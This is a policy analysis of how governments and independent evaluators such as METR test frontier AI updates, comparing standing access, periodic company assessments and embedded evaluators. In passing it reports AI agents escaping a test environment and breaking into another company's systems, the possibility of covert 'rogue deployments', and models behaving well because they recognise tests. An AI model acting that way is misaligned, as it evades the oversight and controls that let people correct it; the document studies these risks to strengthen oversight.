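Standing access would save time in the following hypothetical case. A developer has a checkpoint ready 15 working days before it plans to release an update, and a government team of four has already tested the previous version.

Under the one-off arrangement, the developer contacts the team on day 1, and no contract covers the update. Under standing access, the developer gives notice a week earlier, and the team still has its accounts, its software and its results for the previous version. In both cases elicitation takes four days and analysis takes two.

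| Working day | One-off test | Standing access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negotiate scope and secrecy | Check that the software works with the update |
| 2–3 | Continue negotiating | Run the agreed tests, with a few control tasks on the previous version |
| 4–5 | Open accounts and set up the software | Elicitation |
| 6–7 | Run the tests on both versions | Elicitation |
| 8 | Finish those tests | Analysis |
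| 9 | Elicitation | Analysis |
| 10 | Elicitation | Report findings to the developer |
| 11–12 | Elicitation | Developer responds; team answers questions |
| 13–14 | Analysis | Repeat some tests on the final checkpoint |
| 15 | Report findings to the developer | Correct or confirm the report |
| 16 | Release | Release |

Standing access saves five days: three on the contract, one on set-up and one on comparison data. It doesn't shorten elicitation, because the team still has to find out what works with the new model. It doesn't shorten analysis either. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, explained in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that an agent can book the right flight and still make a huge mistake on the way, so somebody has to look at all its steps.

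The five days come at the end, when they are most useful. Under the one-off arrangement, the developer learns of a serious problem the day before release and must delay or go ahead despite it, whereas standing access gives it a week to respond and lets the team check the version the public will get.

The saving depends heavily on the assumption about contracts. The institutes already have agreements with the main developers, and if those cover updates, the one-off test would end on day 12 and standing access would save only two days. A developer could also reduce the saving by starting contract talks while it is still training the model. If an update has new tools that force the team to change its software, the stored results would no longer be comparable. The team would then need the full set-up and a full rerun of the previous version, which would eliminate even the two-day saving.

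### Leaks, trade secrets and independence

Standing access gives thieves more time to steal a model. If a developer releases eight updates a year and opens a one-week window for each, an outside account can reach unreleased models on 56 days of the year, compared with all 365 for a permanent account. Access also carries risks besides theft. In their paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues warn that a dishonest tester could use a helpful-only version to prepare a cyber-attack, and that information about weaknesses in the filters could leak to people who would exploit them.

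They think developers can manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as screening staff, recording all of testers' activity and giving each person only the access their job requires. One of their suggestions, temporary accounts that expire automatically, conflicts with lasting credentials. A sensible compromise would be to keep lasting accounts but enable the unfiltered models only for an agreed testing period. That would remove most of the extra exposure and take testers little time.

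Standing access makes commercial secrets harder to protect, because the tester learns a company's release plans and may also see its competitors' unreleased models. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers can unintentionally carry knowledge from one company to another. Non-disclosure terms help, but they can keep results from the public for too long. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published for its private testers, general confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. A company that releases eight updates a year would have released 16 more by then. With standing access, an unreleased version would always be in testing, so a developer could object that almost any comparison revealed something confidential. A fairer rule would let testers publish their results for each version once that version is public, even if the next one is still secret.

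Testers who work with the same company for years may also become reluctant to embarrass it. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that a government evaluator has to hire people from the leading AI companies because hardly anyone else has the skills. She therefore wants rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods for staff who move between the evaluator and the companies. Companies would also help write the tests, so she wants the public body to publish its methods, have others validate them and keep the final say over the tests' content. For assessors based inside companies, Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who don't work at the developer periodically review the findings. The same check would suit a standing government team.

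A developer that sees the same tests every month may train its models to pass them, even unintentionally. A standing arrangement should therefore keep most tests private, as UK AISI did with its cyber challenges in 2024, and replace some of them regularly.

### Licensing by another name

Critics with quite different politics worry that government testing will turn into a permit system. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that if the White House vets models before release, it can demand concessions from companies because it can hold up their revenue. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, contends that President Trump has already created "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" in near-total secrecy and without authority from Congress. LawAI, a legal research institute, interprets the June 2026 export controls similarly, because they effectively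 made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 from the public.

ARI (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, claims that the administration is "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria. The public record contains one clear case, the June controls, and reports of requests to delay sharing models with Britain. There may be others, since the reviews are secret.

Standing access could make this worse. A government that sees every update has a chance to object every few weeks, and a company that depends on its goodwill may hesitate to refuse an informal request. But access doesn't have to include the power to block a release, and a tester without that power has less leverage. *Check Before Launch*, by the centrist think tank Third Way, argues that the government already has a standing veto and that formal rules would restrain it. Third Way wants decisions to block a model to be temporary and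 reversible, and safety evaluations to be as public as practicable. This is a good answer to concerns about arbitrary decisions, but a weaker one to critics who oppose any government veto.

### Too few staff, and withdrawal at will

A tester with access to every checkpoint may still lack the time to examine them. The American centre's $10 million a year would pay for about 28 technical staff if it spent nothing on computing. Even with tiered testing, 40 updates a year would occupy nearly two-thirds of them.

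Khan thinks expert staff and classified computers will be a bigger constraint than ordinary computing costs, even with the $100 million a year implied by a draft bill in Congress. That is probably right for short tests, but less certain for long simulated cyber-attacks, which use far more computing.

A staff shortage is a reason not to promise to test every update, but it is a weak reason to refuse standing access. A team with that access can use the notice of each update and a short set of tests to decide which updates deserve more attention. It should record the ones it didn't examine, so that nobody assumes it tested them all.

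The most serious problem with a voluntary arrangement is that access can be withdrawn. Anthropic has said it already submits its systems to both institutes before deployment, yet it withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. The White House's reported request in the same dispute suggests that a government can also interrupt access, even when the developer is willing.

A contract could require a developer to give, say, 60 days' notice before ending access and to announce publicly that it had ended access. Those terms would make withdrawal more embarrassing but wouldn't prevent it, and they might not bind a developer whose own government had told it to withdraw. A legal duty would be firmer, but only in the country that imposed it.

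### Proposals for access to updates

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, is the most specific American proposal on testing later model versions. OpenAI wants Congress to require CAISI evaluations of the most capable models before release, once the centre has enough expertise and capacity. The rules would contain "clear thresholds for when subsequent model versions require reevaluation", but OpenAI doesn't say what those thresholds should be. CAISI would recommend changes but couldn't block a release. Developers would publish the findings and their response. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

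The table compares this with two existing sets of rules and with the access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose.

| Proposal or rule | Time for testers | Updates | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Deadline set by law, length not given | Retest above thresholds still to be set | Mandatory test, no power to block |
| Charnock and colleagues | At least 20 business days | Lightest level of access might suit minor updates | Descriptive levels, not a legal duty |
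| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days | No separate rule | Voluntary |
| EU Code, for independent evaluators | At least 20 business days for most tests | Included, unless an exemption applies | Voluntary to sign, but signatories use it to show compliance with binding law |

None of the four would give a government every new checkpoint by default. OpenAI's comes closest to legally requiring repeat tests, but its thresholds would have to compare each update with the last version CAISI evaluated. Otherwise, small gains could add up without a retest.

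Khan observes that the deadline would make the rule weakest when CAISI was busiest, because a missed deadline would allow the release. If CAISI formed two teams of 12 from its 28 people, and each team spent 20 business days on a full test, they could complete about 22 tests a year. If the thresholds required a test for all 40 updates, the other 18 could legally be released untested. Khan suggests matching CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations, or giving it a limited extension when it misses a deadline. An extension would help with a temporary rush, but with a permanent shortage the queue would keep growing.

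OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI had working methods, the state laws would lapse while the federal system was unfinished. California's requirement to publish a report on a substantially modified model could then end before anyone had set federal thresholds for retesting updates. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* repeats that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems and that this work should strengthen CAISI.

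Anthropic would give the government more power. Under its June framework (Anthropic, 2026), developers would test their own models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to an agency with authority to act on them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that the government should be able to block or deter dangerous releases, with safeguards against misuse of that power, and that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach. Khan compares the plan to US aircraft approval and says the government could also reverse a release that fails. This power would suit updates particularly well, because the developer can usually restore the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day.

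## Embedded evaluators and periodic company-wide assessments

Even with standing access, a government would be testing one version after another. Some outside assessors now examine the whole company, because part of the risk comes from models that a developer uses internally, and tests timed to a product launch aren't designed to catch it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

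Assessors can examine a company periodically or work inside it as *embedded evaluators*. For updates, an important question is how each arrangement treats a version released the day after the assessors finish.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot exercise. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and non-public information about the model's abilities, how staff used and monitored AI agents, and how fast its models were improving. METR drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and incidents that companies had reported to it privately, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

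METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report, which came out on 19 May. METR didn't have this freedom when it tested single models. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol a month later, METR still needed OpenAI's approval for the text.

METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made it highly robust against efforts to stop it. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

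METR acknowledges several limits of the pilot. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and left. Companies could remove or anonymise non-public details, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR says its need for good relations with the companies influenced these choices, but it stands by its conclusions. Readers therefore learn about the four companies as a group but little about which had the weakest protections.

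For risks from misalignment, METR considers this kind of assessment much more promising than testing a single model at its public release. METR designed the method and so has a stake in it, but the argument is convincing for agents that a company already uses internally. It is less convincing for biological misuse, where the danger depends heavily on who can use the model.

A version released on 17 March would already have existed on 16 March, so METR might have examined it, or a stronger model, before the public got it. This is an advantage over examining only released products. But METR's conclusion wouldn't cover a stronger model that finished training in April. Anthropic alone released Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5 before METR began its next such exercise on 12 August.

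### The second exercise

METR tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026, but the exercise it published on 5 November was narrower. It covered only Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and examined how much AI was accelerating the company's own research.

Over 11 weeks, METR interviewed staff and studied data on training, computing and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

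Anthropic's system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR explained that its figure was higher because it included models Anthropic hadn't released. An outsider who could see only public versions would have underestimated the pace.

Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. His reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

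If METR's estimate is about right, periodic assessments also go out of date faster than they used to. Anthropic would now make about as much progress in a six-month gap between assessments as it previously made in a year.

### Reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports

Outsiders can also review a developer's analysis instead of doing their own. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk that the model would sabotage people's work. METR published its review on 12 March, five weeks after the release. By then Anthropic had revised the report, so METR reviewed both versions.

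METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main objection was that the model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Anthropic's alignment assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR suspected it had missed more.

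METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence doesn't exist when an update ships, so a review before release would have had to rely only on the arguments, including the ones METR considered weak.

A second review shows how an assessment can fall behind model releases. Anthropic argued in its February Risk Report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded on 8 May that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had announced the stronger Mythos Preview a month earlier, so the claim METR criticised no longer covered Anthropic's best model. METR's *Updates* lists two reviews of the August Risk Report, dated 20 October and 5 November, after Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 had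 come out in September.

### Working inside the developer

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues define an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Regulators already use similar arrangements in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

In the first, in March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. In the second, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't query the model involved or directly examine relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In the third, which METR reported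 on 22 October, one person from each organisation spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. The first and third both uncovered previously unknown weaknesses.

Charnock and colleagues want these arrangements to become continuous, with public reports at least every quarter. Serious incidents and "material changes" would prompt targeted investigations. If a developer can't yet host a permanent team, they would accept periodic reviews with extra checks after such events, but only as an interim measure. Evaluators would take unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body.

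An embedded team, like a government team with standing access, should be able to respond faster to an update. It can also see sensitive material under physical controls that remote access can't match. Embedding evaluators risks leaks and takes staff time, and their findings could create legal trouble for the developer. One suggestion for limiting leaks is to supervise evaluators and restrict what they can take off site.

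For now, the authors focus on risks from a developer's internal use of AI. They would start with agent monitoring and permissions, and with alignment throughout a model's life. An embedded team with these priorities could miss an update that gave the public more help with virology, unless specialists such as SecureBio also tested it.

### What the companies promised, and what they have done

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access too. Later that month both companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged in the accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. An auditor could probably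 fulfil its role by examining a company's safety controls without testing any particular update, as in Illinois's annual audit.

Anthropic first chose the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that the details were still being worked out. Anthropic is paying for the work, whereas METR accepts no payment for its assessments. Anthropic and Accenture also already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic for survival, but it has a customer relationship to protect.

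On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't block publication, and METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes this arrangement as the top of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without permission but have less access. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

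These terms followed a dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators new to the work. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

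OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | Analysing models during training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
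| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests after post-training |

Embedded evaluation matters for updates because most of them come from further training. An assessor who follows a training run can spot a problem in time for the developer to change the training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that worked inside OpenAI for four months and had the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

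OpenAI gives each assessor "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on the task, while the METR team at Anthropic starts with broad access, minus certain categories that Anthropic excludes. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), NPR judged the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), who publishes as thezvi, agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but welcomed the choice of assessors and hoped that the pilot would lead to the fuller version.

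### How much confidence each kind of assessment supports

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an audit's conclusions can be trusted. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest level, they could rule out material deception by the company.

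| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice | Recommended baseline for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a broader look at company-wide risk | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Auditors take progressively less on trust and examine more of the company | Not yet feasible |

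METR's four-company report probably falls between the first two levels. It covered whole companies and used a lot of private information, but some conclusions relied on the companies' word, such as their statement that they hadn't intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible.

Findings at any level can expire quickly, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to periodically examine slow-moving matters, such as governance, and to do a separate review when the company makes a major release.

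### An update released the day after the assessment ends

| Arrangement | What outsiders may know on release day | When they look next |
|---|---|---|
| A test for each release | The previous version's results | When the developer offers the update for testing |
| A periodic company assessment | The update itself, if it was among the internal models they examined | At the next round |
| An embedded team with a fixed term | How the developer trained the update | No date, if the team has left |
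| A continuing embedded team | How the developer trained the update | Immediately, if it has time |

Suppose a company releases an update every five weeks, and assessors visit for four weeks every six months and publish a report nine weeks after each visit, about as long as METR took in 2026. If the company releases an update the day after a visit ends, and no assessor has seen it, the next visit begins 22 weeks later, when four newer versions are already out. The public would read about the update 35 weeks after its release, if the assessors still considered it relevant enough to include.

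Testing each release can avoid that delay, but only if the developer submits the update. METR still tests individual releases alongside its other work.

A continuing team comes closest to closing the gap in outside testing, but it couldn't fully test every update. At 240 person-days per full test, METR's six people at Anthropic could do about five a year if they did nothing else, and Anthropic releases more updates than that.

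Such a team would be more useful for deciding which updates need a full test. An embedded evaluator could read the transcripts behind a judgement like Anthropic's that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5, ask for more runs, and call in biologists if the evidence looked weak. METR can't stop Anthropic from releasing an update it objected to. If its objection appeared only in a quarterly report, Anthropic could release two newer versions before the public read it.
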